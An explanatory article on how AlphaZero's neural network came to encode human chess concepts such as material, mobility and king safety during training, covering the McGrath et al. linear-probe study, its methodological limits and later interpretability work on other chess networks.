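# When AlphaZero learned human chess concepts during training

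## AlphaZero, its training run and the chess concepts that were tracked

AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined copies of its neural network from many points in training. They found that the network had learned to encode ideas human players use to judge a position, such as what the pieces are worth, how freely they move and how safe the king is. Many of these ideas could first be read from the network at about the same time, around 32,000 steps into a run of one million.

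Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs shared a design that Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function tries out sequences of moves, and an evaluation function scores how good each resulting position is. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way, and so did Stockfish, an open-source engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand, term by term.

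In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the hand-written evaluation used in conventional chess engines with a neural network. Their program, AlphaZero, had no piece values, opening book or endgame tables. It trained for nine hours (700,000 steps and 44 million games) and overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours, at about step 300,000. In a 100-game match at one minute a move, the trained program won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It had also independently discovered the twelve openings that people play most often, an early hint that self-taught chess and human chess overlap.

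### The network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a look-ahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses the network to explore possible continuations.

The network's input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8-by-8 grid with one number for each square of the board. Twelve planes show where the pieces stand, one for each piece type of each side, with a 1 on every square that such a piece occupies and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The input includes these 14 planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The remaining seven planes hold the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. Queens and pawns have separate planes, but nothing in the input marks a queen as worth more than a pawn.

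The planes then pass through 20 residual blocks. Each block computes a correction to the numbers it receives and adds it to them, so z_{d+1} = z_d + f(z_d), where z_d stands for the numbers at depth d and f is two layers of convolution. These numbers are the network's activations, and each depth has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 of them, or 256 per square. A convolution combines each square only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a bishop in one corner takes several blocks to reach the opposite corner. It therefore makes sense to ask at what depth a concept appears, as well as when in training.

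The last block feeds two output stages, called heads. The policy head gives a probability to each of 4,672 moves (73 types of move from each of the 64 squares), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. These probabilities, before any search, are called the policy prior. The value head outputs one number between -1 and 1, the expected result for the side to move, where -1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.

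### The training loop

The network starts with random weights and nearly uniform move preferences. It improves through self-play, in which the program plays both sides of its training games.

For every move in such a game, MCTS runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves with a high prior, moves that scored well in earlier simulations, and moves that earlier simulations seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that value to update the average for each move that led there. After 800 simulations, the share of visits that each available move received forms a new probability distribution, π, and the program picks its move from π. The game ends with a result z, which is -1, 0 or 1.

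Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

v is the value head's prediction and p is the policy prior. The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The second shrinks as the prior moves towards the search's distribution, and the third, scaled by a constant c, discourages large weights. A training step is one update of the weights by gradient descent on this loss.

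On the first move of the game, an untrained network gives each of White's 20 legal moves a prior of about 5%. If the search spends 30% of its visits on 1. e4, the advance of the king's pawn, the update raises that move's prior from 5% towards 30%, and the next search starts out favouring it. The newer network plays the next games, and because the search improves on the raw prior, those games tend to be slightly better than the ones already in the training data. The only human judgement in the loop is in the rules and the form of the planes.

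AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, used a new network for self-play only after it had beaten the old one by a margin of 55%. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues dropped that test and updated a single network continually. A jump in AlphaZero's abilities therefore cannot come from a stronger network passing the test and replacing the old one.

McGrath and colleagues studied new runs of 1,000,000 steps, a length they call arbitrary and slightly longer than the original. They saved a copy of the network, a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. If these runs kept roughly the pace of the 2017 one, step 32,000 falls long before the program could match a strong engine. They examined the network without the search, so their results concern what AlphaZero has available before it searches. The move the prior ranks first may differ from the one the full program would play.

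### Why this program, and why chess

Researchers had already found human ideas inside neural networks. Single neurons in an image classifier respond to mountain tops or snow, and some language models reproduce the grammatical structure of sentences. But people made the data behind those networks, and for classifiers people also chose the categories, so the overlap could be an inheritance. AlphaZero trained on no human games. If something like king safety turns up in its activations, the likeliest source is the game itself. (The rules and the board-shaped architecture did come from people, so "from scratch" means from there.)

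Chess also suits this kind of research because engine programmers had already spent decades turning vague human ideas into something a computer can measure, a step that hampers similar work in other fields. Stockfish describes a position by a list of hand-made features φ(s), multiplies each by a weight from w, and adds up the results: v = φ(s)ᵀw. Each feature is a small program that turns a position into a number. In the study, a concept is any function, fixed in advance by people, that assigns a number or a yes/no label to a position. For example, whether the side to move still has both its bishops is a concept with the value 1 or 0.

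McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. The Stockfish concepts are variants of 13 basic scores, each for one side or one phase of the game. The researchers chose version 8, which was already old, because existing commentary compared AlphaZero's play with that version.

### What the concepts measure

Most of the Stockfish scores are differences between White's and Black's values. In the part of the engine's middlegame evaluation reproduced on a University of Vermont course page, the program computes a term such as mobility for White, flips the colours on the board, computes the term again and subtracts. Stockfish does this with one set of values for the middlegame and another for the endgame, then blends the two results according to how far the game has gone. The study mainly uses these blended differences,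 from the perspective of the side to move.

Material is the value of the pieces. Beginners count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. If White has a rook where Black has a knight and all else is equal, White is ahead by 2. The study tracks both this count and Stockfish's more elaborate score, in which the values change with the phase of the game, as separate concepts.

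Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack. On an empty board, a knight attacks two squares from the corner and eight from the centre. Stockfish 12, whose source code Debian hosts, scores a knight's mobility in the middlegame at −12 points for two squares and +33 for eight. It leaves out some squares, including those that enemy pawns control, since a knight could hardly settle there. The study used an earlier version of Stockfish, whose numbers may differ.

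King safety is the most intricate of the four main concepts. It combines the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king with the shelter that the king's own pawns give. If a white knight is on g5 and the black king is on g8, the knight attacks f7 and h7, next to the king, and the Stockfish 12 code adds 2 to White's count of attacks. The code also weights attackers by type, with 81 for a knight and only 10 for a queen, whose danger enters through other terms. These weights come from tuning the whole sum until the engine plays well, so a single score need not match what a player means by "king safety".

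Threats scores attacks on enemy pieces, including attacks on undefended pieces and attacks that are one move away. Suppose White has a pawn on e4 and Black has a rook on d6. If the pawn can safely advance to e5, where it would attack the rook, White earns points before the pawn moves. Of the four concepts, Threats mixes fact and opinion most visibly, because whether the pawn can attack the rook is a fact, but the programmer chooses how many points that is worth.

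The study's analysis of AlphaZero's evaluation also includes scores for space and imbalance. Space is the number of safe squares available to a side's knights and bishops on the four central files, from its own second to fourth ranks. Imbalance compares the mix of pieces and scores a pair of bishops above a bishop and a knight, although the beginner's count treats them as equal.

Material, mobility, king safety and space are common concepts, all in the Chessprogramming wiki's list of basic evaluation features, but another engine would score them differently from Stockfish. A network could therefore evaluate king safety very well and still differ from Stockfish 8 on how safe a given king is.

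### The study and its two versions

The researchers came from DeepMind and Google Brain, then another Google AI laboratory, and the last author listed is Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2022. The journal version added Martin Wattenberg of Harvard as an author.

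The study trains a simple linear model, or probe, to predict each concept from the activations at each depth and checkpoint, then measures how well the same concepts predict the value head's output. It also tracks how the policy prior changes on a chosen set of positions and compares this with centuries of recorded human games. Kramnik gave his opinion of matches between early checkpoints before he saw the other results.

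The remaining line of analysis uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no predefined list of concepts. It breaks the activations of each block into 36 recurring patterns, which the researchers then tried to interpret. One pattern in the third block tracks how many enemy pieces can move to each square. Most patterns in the later blocks remain unexplained. The examples in the preprint come from the fully trained network, so they help to show that AlphaZero has human-like features but give little evidence of when those features formed.

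The preprint and the journal version share their methods and main conclusions, but the preprint is longer and has experiments that the journal's main text leaves out, including a comparison of tactical and positional openings. Some of their dates also differ. In the preprint, AlphaZero's evaluation begins to use material at 16,000 training steps, whereas in the journal version material's weight is already statistically distinguishable from zero at 2,000. The journal's figure comes with confidence intervals over three runs from different random starting points (seeds), so it is the better guide to when the first trace appears, though the weight may still be small at that point.

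Outside researchers cannot repeat the measurements on the same network. DeepMind put some of the resulting data online, but according to the journal version, sharing the code or the weights would be technically infeasible. Other researchers therefore have to look for the same pattern in other programs.

The study's record of concepts over training steps raises the questions of whether AlphaZero learned them in a sequence, with some depending on others, and whether it learned each one gradually or within a small part of the run.

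## How a linear probe dates a concept, and what it can miss

To date a concept, McGrath and colleagues applied linear probes at every layer of every checkpoint. A linear probe multiplies each activation in a layer by a weight and adds up the results. If the probes predict king safety poorly at one checkpoint and well at a later one, the activations changed between the two in a way that bears on king safety.

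### Training the probes

The researchers picked 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive and computed the concept values and AlphaZero's activations for every position in them. After removing duplicates, they sampled 100,000 positions to train the probes for each continuous concept, such as the mobility score, plus 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for testing. They used the same procedure for the 93 Stockfish 8 concepts and for their own 116.

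Some yes/no concepts are rare. If only one position in 50 contained a mate threat, a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 98% of the time. The researchers therefore used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions for each yes/no concept, which left one concept with only 50,363 training positions.

For a continuous concept, the probe's prediction is

g(z) = w·z + b

where z is the list of 16,384 activations after one block, w holds a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. For a yes/no concept, the probe passes this sum through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. AlphaZero's own weights stay frozen. Training changes only w and b, to minimise

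(1/N) Σₙ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

over the N training positions, where cₙ is the concept's true value in position n. The first part is the average squared error. In the second part, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so every weight costs something in proportion to its size. A weight that reduces the error by less than it costs stays at exactly zero, and the finished probe uses only a small fraction of the activations. Statisticians call this an L1 penalty and the resulting probe sparse. The number λ sets the price. The researchers tried 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for continuous concepts and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes/no concepts, and used the tuning positions to choose between them.

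The penalty is meant partly to stop a probe with 16,384 free weights from fitting chance patterns in its 100,000 examples. It is also meant to keep the probe too simple to work out the concept itself. A powerful enough model could calculate mobility from the piece positions alone, so its high score would be weak evidence of what AlphaZero had learned.

Each combination of concept, depth and checkpoint has its own probe, so there are 4,180 probes for the 20 blocks of a single checkpoint. For each concept, the researchers plotted the scores on a grid they call a what-when-where plot, with training steps on one axis and depth on the other. All the probes in a grid are trained the same way on the same positions, so a difference between two checkpoints has to come from the network.

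### Scoring a probe

The score for a continuous concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

with both sums running over the test positions. Here c is the true value, g the probe's prediction and c̄ the average of the true values. The top of the fraction is the probe's total squared error, and the bottom is the error from guessing the average every time.

Suppose that in four test positions the side to move is 3 pawns behind, 1 behind, 1 ahead and 3 ahead. Always guessing the average, 0, gives a total squared error of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. A probe that predicts −2, −1, 0 and 3 has an error of 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so its r² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Another probe predicts −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. It ranks the positions correctly and identifies which side is ahead in each, but its error is 5 and its r² is 0.75. An L1 penalty tends to produce predictions like these, too close to the average, because it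 also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero.

For yes/no concepts the score is 2 × (share of correct answers) − 1, so 50% correct scores 0, 75% scores 0.5 and 100% scores 1. That puts both kinds of concept on a similar scale, but even when a probe scores high on a rare concept, most of its detections in ordinary games can be false. A probe that is right 95% of the time on a balanced test scores 0.9. In ordinary games where one position in 50 contains a mate threat, it would raise about 49 false alarms for every 19 threats it caught.

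### The baselines

Every what-when-where plot includes the raw input (depth 0) and a network with random weights (step 0) as baselines.

The raw-input baseline identifies concepts that are easy to read from the board itself, such as how many pieces a side has. The untrained network is a useful second baseline because even random weights can help a probe. They mix the 7,616 numbers of the input into 16,384 new ones, and some of those mixtures may happen to correlate with a concept. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), for example, probes could already detect a material advantage and a mate threat at the start of training on a 6-by-6 board. In AlphaZero, many concepts score low both on the raw input (depth 0) and in the untrained network (step 0), so McGrath and colleagues could attribute the later rise to training.

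For the remaining baseline, the researchers replaced the concept with a random number for each position. Probes trained on these random labels scored zero everywhere. This is a weaker check than it sounds, because each probe is scored on positions it wasn't trained on, and nothing can predict fresh random numbers. Even a probe that had memorised its whole training set would score about zero or worse. The baseline would expose a mistake such as test positions leaking into the training set, but it can't show how much of a concept's score comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the network. The selectivity control that researchers have used with the board game Hex is designed to test that.

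### Why a layer can make a concept easier to read

The pieces on the board already determine every concept, so a layer cannot contain information about mobility that the input lacks. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before it, and by the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, such a function can lose information about its input but never create any.

A layer can make the information easier or harder to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to reversibly scrambling a photograph's pixels, which preserves the information but makes the picture much harder to understand. In chess, a bishop on a1 can capture a queen on h8 only if all six squares between them are empty. A weighted sum of the input can give points for the bishop, the queen and each empty square, but it can't require all of them at once. If the network has computed whether the capture is possible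 and stored the answer in one activation, a weighted sum needs only that activation.

Predictive V-information makes this idea precise. It measures how much an observer can learn about something using only a certain family of models. If those models are linear functions, this quantity is proportional to the r² of the best one. On this reading, a rising score means the network has made more of the concept available to a linear observer.

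The probes in the study are sparse, so they are not the best linear functions. For example, the beginner's count of material is exactly a weighted sum of the input planes: add 9 for every square with one's own queen, subtract 9 for every square with an enemy queen, and so on. This sum needs about 600 weights, because pawns can stand on 48 squares and the other pieces on 64. A probe without a sparsity penalty would score a perfect 1 on the raw input. In the preprint, however, the difference in material becomes predictable only after training, even under this simple count. The researchers attribute this to the penalty, which limits the probe to a small part of the input, whereas the later layers of a trained network hold the difference in a compact form.

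The rise for this concept therefore marks when AlphaZero concentrated the material balance in a few activations, since a linear probe without a penalty could have read it all along. The probes do predict each side's own total from the raw input. One likely reason is that a side's total falls a long way during a game, while the difference stays near zero in most positions, so there is less variation to offset the penalty on the weights.

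### What a rising score can date

The same penalty may affect other concepts. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a group of 64 activations, one for each square, that switch on wherever an enemy queen can be captured. Together they contain all the information, but a sparse probe may put weight only on the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. In the study, a disproportionate share of the low-scoring concepts involve pawns, perhaps because there are more pawns than other pieces, so the relevant information is spread more widely. If a network first spreads a concept over the board and later gathers it together, the probe will date the concept too late. If the network never gathers it, the probe may not find it at all. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest other kinds of probes that might do better, but they consider some sparsity essential with so many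 activations.

Correlation between concepts can cause the opposite error. A side with an extra rook usually has more squares to move to, so a probe for mobility could score well above zero by using only material. If the two had a correlation of 0.6 in the test positions, material alone would give a mobility score of 0.36. None of the three baselines would reveal this, because the network has learned something, but not the concept named on the plot. Several concepts that become readable together on the timeline might therefore partly reflect one underlying signal.

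The researchers argue that if a probe relies on a stand-in for the concept, the stand-in must at least work on new positions, because they test the probe on a separate set. They concede that this can't settle whether the network computes the concept itself. Changing one concept while holding the others fixed would help, but this is difficult in chess. For example, if an enemy queen is pinned in front of its king, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so changing one concept also changes another.

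A low score can also mean that the network and Stockfish value things differently. Probes do fairly poorly at predicting Stockfish's threats score, which depends partly on the points a programmer chose, but they do well on more specific facts, such as whether the enemy queen can be captured or whether the opponent threatens mate. The researchers conclude that the network does compute threats, and that either it values them differently from Stockfish or the information is too spread out for a sparse probe. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues report that the match with Stockfish's threats score first improves as AlphaZero gets stronger and then gets worse, a decline that could easily be mistaken for forgetting.

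The researchers found direct evidence of such a disagreement in Stockfish's total score for a position. They examined the largest 0.05% of errors made by the most accurate probe, at block 10 of the final network. In all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, typically in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to handle unfinished exchanges, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway, so its network has to anticipate the recapture. The errors therefore make sense in chess terms, and the researchers say this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried. Some of the gap between 0.75 and 1 is probably a difference between the two engines that would remain however much AlphaZero learned.

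The test positions come from human games, so the test stays the same while AlphaZero's own style of play changes. This is a good reason to use them. But the early checkpoints have trained only on games between very weak players, which contain few positions like those in the ChessBase archive, so a low score may partly reflect unfamiliar positions.

How much this matters for AlphaZero is unknown, but a study of another network gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes on ordinary positions and then tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start. With their sparse linear probe, accuracy fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points for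 all six concepts. For knight outposts, it fell from 84% to 72%. It fell 4 points even for control of the centre, which means the same thing in both games. The drop shows that a probe's score depends on the positions as well as the network. It does not show that the concepts were missing, because the Chess960 set has only 240 positions and the network itself plays the variant much worse.

No particular score marks a concept as present, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a concept scores 0.1 at step 16,000, 0.4 at step 32,000 and 0.7 at step 64,000. A threshold of 0.3 dates the concept to step 32,000, while a threshold of 0.6 dates it to step 64,000. The researchers find sharp jumps to high values more convincing than slow climbs, though they offer this as an intuition. The intuition is reasonable, but using it to decide which concepts count would bias the list towards concepts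 learned abruptly. For a concept whose score rises slowly, the whole curve is more informative than a single date.

### Readable and used

A probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network ignores. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes show correlation, not causation. They looked for signs that the network uses the concepts by testing whether the same concepts predict the value head's output, but that is also a correlation. More recent studies of other chess networks show how much the information a probe can find may differ from the information the network uses.

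Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. Because the rating is an input, the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. They collected more than a million positions in which the network blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one, then trained probes for 172 yes/no concepts at each of 11 settings. The probes' average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point across the settings, while the share of best moves ranged from 14.4% at ratings below 1200 to 89.4% at 1800–1999.

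To test whether the network's knowledge at low rating settings was usable, Jiao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only its last layer, which turns activations into moves. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose to 82.8%. The share was still 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only activations from the highest setting. The low-rating activations therefore held most of the information needed to find the best move, but the original last layer did not use it to choose that move.

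Maia-2 learns to reproduce the mistakes of weak players, while an early AlphaZero checkpoint plays badly because its weights are still poor. The study therefore gives no reason to think that AlphaZero had hidden skill at step 16,000. But it does show that probe scores can stay flat while play changes enormously, so AlphaZero's play could also have kept improving long after a probe could detect a concept.

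In the 270-million-parameter network, Lomasov and colleagues found that probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but typically only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. They take this as a sign that the deeper layers, which drive the strong play, move away from human concepts. AlphaZero shows a similar decline for threats, material and imbalance, but McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may have used the information and then discarded it, or may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last layer would misdate or miss such concepts, which is a good reason to probe every layer.

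To find out whether a network uses something, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* with Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. They studied its network without the search. The network is a transformer, in which each square has its own activations and the layers pass information between squares. The researchers assembled about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. For each puzzle, they made a copy with a small change to the board, such as a missing piece, and ran the network on both. They then inserted the activations of a single square from the altered run into the original run, a technique called activation patching.

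Patching layer 10 at the square where the player's second move in the winning line would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square with no special role in the puzzle cut them by only 0.55 on average. A probe could also predict that second move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. Together, these results indicate that the network represents a future move, and the patching shows that this representation affects what it plays.

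Probing and patching don't always agree. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines in the same network. Probes could also find information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on the chosen move. Cruz warns that a probe can pick up information that the network encodes but doesn't use for its final choice. Patching can also miss effects that spread across many parts of the network, so the opponent's replies may still matter indirectly.

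Information can affect a network's output without determining it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output did not. Patching showed that information about future moves still had a causal effect on the output in these puzzles, and probes could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy. But 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously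 solved, so the preference for safety is not simply a defect.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar case in a newer Leela network. White can checkmate immediately with a queen move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. By suppressing individual features in the network and measuring how its move probabilities changed, the researchers traced the low probability to too much weight on defending a pawn on g2.

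None of these studies intervened on the same network at different points in its training. Jenner and colleagues studied a single finished network, which Cruz also used, and Lin and colleagues studied another. Sandmann and colleagues found overridden solutions in several Leela networks but ran causal tests on only one. Jenner and colleagues also used a weaker network, but only to select hard puzzles and design the changes to the board. The Maia-2 study also used one fixed set of weights.

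To find when the network began using a concept, an experimenter would need to repeat the same interventions at a series of checkpoints. They could change the activations that a probe uses to predict, for example, whether the enemy queen can be captured, and look for the first checkpoint at which the network's moves or evaluation respond. McGrath and colleagues discuss this kind of experiment but did not run it on AlphaZero. They warn that the altered activations might be unlike any the network normally produces, so that its output would no longer make sense.

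## The common rise in probe scores near 32,000 training steps

For many of the 209 concepts, probe scores are low on the raw input and in the untrained network, and they stay low at every depth until about step 32,000, 3.2% of the way through training. After that step, scores rise quickly across the first blocks of the network and level off, typically from about block 10 of 20. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has finished computing these concepts by the middle of the network. They suggest that the later blocks either choose the move or compute things not among the 209 concepts.

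The 32,000-step figure is approximate. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues write that probe scores for many concepts begin to improve around 32,000 steps, but they also report that the score for the probe of Stockfish's total evaluation starts to rise after 16,000, and that a wide range of concepts show the same pattern. Most of the dates they mention are 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 steps, each double the one before. For many concepts the rise probably begins between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and how sudden it looks depends partly on whether one counts steps or doublings.

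### Stockfish's total score

Stockfish 8's total score combines all its terms, such as material and king safety, into one number for the position. Early in training, probes barely predict it. The r² begins to climb after 16,000 steps, exceeds 0.75 by step 64,000 at a depth of about 10 blocks, and levels off at step 128,000.

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the probe's typical error is half the typical spread of the scores (the square root of a quarter). If the total scores in a set of positions are typically about 2 pawns from their average, the probe is typically off by about 1 pawn. That is accurate enough to tell when one side is clearly better, but a pawn is a large advantage between strong players.

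AlphaZero trains for another 872,000 steps after the score levels off. If it kept roughly the pace of the 2017 run, which overtook Stockfish 8 at about step 300,000, it passed Stockfish well after its activations stopped getting better at predicting Stockfish's evaluation. Whatever it learned in between was either outside Stockfish's formula or about positions where the two engines disagree, such as unfinished exchanges.

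The total score is also weak evidence of which ideas the network had learned. Material makes up a large part of most evaluations, so a probe could predict much of the total from the material balance alone. Probe results for the separate concepts are better evidence that the network had learned more than material.

### Mobility, king safety and attacks

McGrath and colleagues report that the r² for mobility, king safety and threats rises sharply at about 32,000 steps. At about the same point, the three concepts begin to weigh substantially in the network's own evaluation. Material could account for part of the rise, since it correlates with these scores and the baselines can't separate the two.

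This objection applies less to some of the yes/no concepts. Whether a king is in check, for example, has little to do with who has more pieces. In the trained network, the scores for two of these concepts, whether the side to move is in check and whether it can capture the enemy queen, rise step by step over the early blocks.

McGrath and colleagues attribute this slope to the convolutions, which carry information only a short way in each block. The earliest blocks can represent a capture only if the capturing piece is close to the queen, and a probe can detect a capture from across the board only some blocks later. A loose correlate of danger, such as the number of pieces near the queen, would be available in the earliest blocks. The gradual rise is therefore consistent with a network that computes where the pieces can move.

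Two analyses that use no list of concepts support the same conclusion, though both examined the fully trained network. The researchers used matrix factorisation and found a pattern that marks possible diagonal moves. In block 1, it covers only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board. Longer moves appear in later blocks. A similar pattern tracks the opponent's diagonal moves.

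The other analysis measured how each activation varied with each number in the input across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Some activations in block 1 respond when either a bishop or a queen stands on a certain square, and others when either a rook or a queen does. The input has a separate plane for each type of piece, so by block 1 the network has already grouped pieces by how they move.

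A pinned pawn is a harder pattern. The side to move has one if the pawn is the only piece between its king and an enemy rook, bishop or queen that would otherwise attack the king. No weighted sum of the input planes can detect this. The journal version plots eight concepts in its main text: this one, total score, check, threats, queen capture, mate threat and two scores for material.

Probes score highly on several of these concepts even though the penalty limits them to a small fraction of the 16,384 activations. McGrath and colleagues call this striking, and take it to mean that parts of the network specialise in ways that correspond to some degree with human concepts.

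### Signs of one-move look-ahead

For most concepts the score levels off by the middle of the network, but for the mate threat it keeps rising through the later blocks. A mate threat exists if the opponent could checkmate immediately if the side to move passed its turn. For example, White's king is on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, the e-file is open, Black has a rook on e8, and no white piece can defend the back rank. If White passes, Black checkmates by moving the rook to e1.

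To detect this, the network has to register that the rook can reach e1, that the king would then have no safe square, and that no defender could capture the rook or block the check. All of this concerns a position that would arise only after the other side moves. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. The journal version is a little more cautious, saying that some one-step planning is "arguably" present. The caution is sensible, since a probe could get part of its score by detecting an exposed king with an enemy queen nearby, which often goes with a mate threat.

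The training loss plausibly explains why such look-ahead forms. It pulls the policy prior towards the search's distribution π. The search follows the opponent's replies, so it gives few visits to a move that allows mate. To match π without searching, the network has to reproduce some of what the search would have found.

The total-score probe's largest errors are further evidence. About 15 of the 30,000 test positions had errors above the researchers' cut-off, and in 12 of those White could capture Black's queen.

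Suppose Black has just taken White's queen on d1 and White's rook can recapture. Until it does, Black is a queen ahead in material. Stockfish's evaluation function returns a score close to that material count, while the probe on AlphaZero's activations returns a score much closer to the balance after the recapture.

These positions also lie close together in the network's activations at block 10. The researchers checked this with t-SNE, a method that plots points with thousands of coordinates in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbouring points close together. The clustering makes it less likely that the 12 errors are accidents of the probe. The researchers picked the positions only by the size of the error, so the shared queen capture is also hard to attribute to selection, though 12 positions is a small sample.

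It is harder to say when in training the look-ahead appears. McGrath and colleagues include the mate threat among the plots that illustrate the common rise near 32,000 steps, but they don't date it separately. The queen captures come from a probe of the final network, which could have learned to anticipate recaptures at any point in training. Anyone with the saved checkpoints could narrow this down by collecting the largest errors at steps 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 and counting how many involve a queen that can be taken. Jenner and colleagues found longer look-ahead in a Leela Chess Zero network, but that network was also finished, so the result doesn't show when the ability developed.

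### Concepts that break the pattern

Probes can predict how many pieces a side has, and the value of those pieces in the beginner's count, at every depth, including the raw input, and at every checkpoint, including step 0. The scores therefore can't show when the network learned these concepts. The bishop pair should be a similarly easy case, since counting the bishops on one input plane is nearly enough to identify it. Any rise in its score would mostly reflect how compactly the network stores the answer, as with the difference between the two sides in the beginner's count.

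Other concepts never become readable. A few score near zero throughout, and some score low even at their peak, such as the number of a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its only bishop. These pawns block the bishop, and players call it a "bad bishop" when there are many of them. A weighted sum of the input cannot compute this number, because whether a pawn counts depends on the colour of the bishop's squares.

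McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the probe's weights hides many pawn concepts. Or AlphaZero may never compute this particular number. It does keep track of pawns, since one activation aligned with the square e4 responds to enemy pawns in the centre in both block 1 and block 20. A low score for a pawn concept therefore doesn't mean that the network ignores pawns, but it also can't show that the network has the players' idea of a bad bishop.

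The plots for threats, material and imbalance are the strangest. In well-trained networks, the scores for these three Stockfish terms peak at an early block and then fall sharply in later ones. For material, this fall begins after about 100,000 training steps, while imbalance scores lower in later blocks than in earlier ones throughout training. The scores for threats first rise as AlphaZero improves and then fall.

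A fall in probe scores with depth needs an explanation, because each block adds its correction to the activations it receives, so information about material remains unless later blocks overwrite it. The network preserves some information and overwrites some. The activation that tracks enemy central pawns passes its information on unchanged for 20 blocks. Another activation, also aligned with e4, first responds to an enemy light-squared bishop in the centre, then to an enemy pawn on e4, and near the end to a knight on c3 that attacks e4. The researchers think that threats, material and imbalance are intermediate results that later blocks need but don't pass on to the output in a simple form.

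The difference in the beginner's count of material becomes easier to read in deeper blocks, while Stockfish's own material score becomes harder. The final blocks evidently still represent who is ahead in material and by roughly how much, but they retain less of Stockfish's piece values, which change over the course of the game. Commentators on AlphaZero's games had already suggested that it judges unequal trades differently from Stockfish 8, and McGrath and colleagues present the falling probe score as evidence for this from inside the network.

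The material score also begins to fall at about the time the training schedule changes. After 100,000 steps, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, drops from 0.2 to 0.02. The total score levels off by 128,000 steps. The timing does not prove that the schedule caused these changes, but the network's training conditions were not constant over the period plotted.

### The second training run

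These results could in principle be accidents of one network's random starting weights. To test this, McGrath and colleagues applied the same probes to a second AlphaZero run from a different seed and made the same plots for the full list of concepts. They describe concept development in the two runs as remarkably consistent.

The agreement between the two runs is good evidence that the pattern is not due to chance. The second run had its own starting weights and generated its own games, so it could have learned the concepts in a different order or at different times. The runs also agree on the depth at which concepts appear. However, the researchers compared the plots by eye and give no figure for how far the times differ. They also report concept probes for only two runs, although they had at least four, since they compare four on their replies to a single opening.

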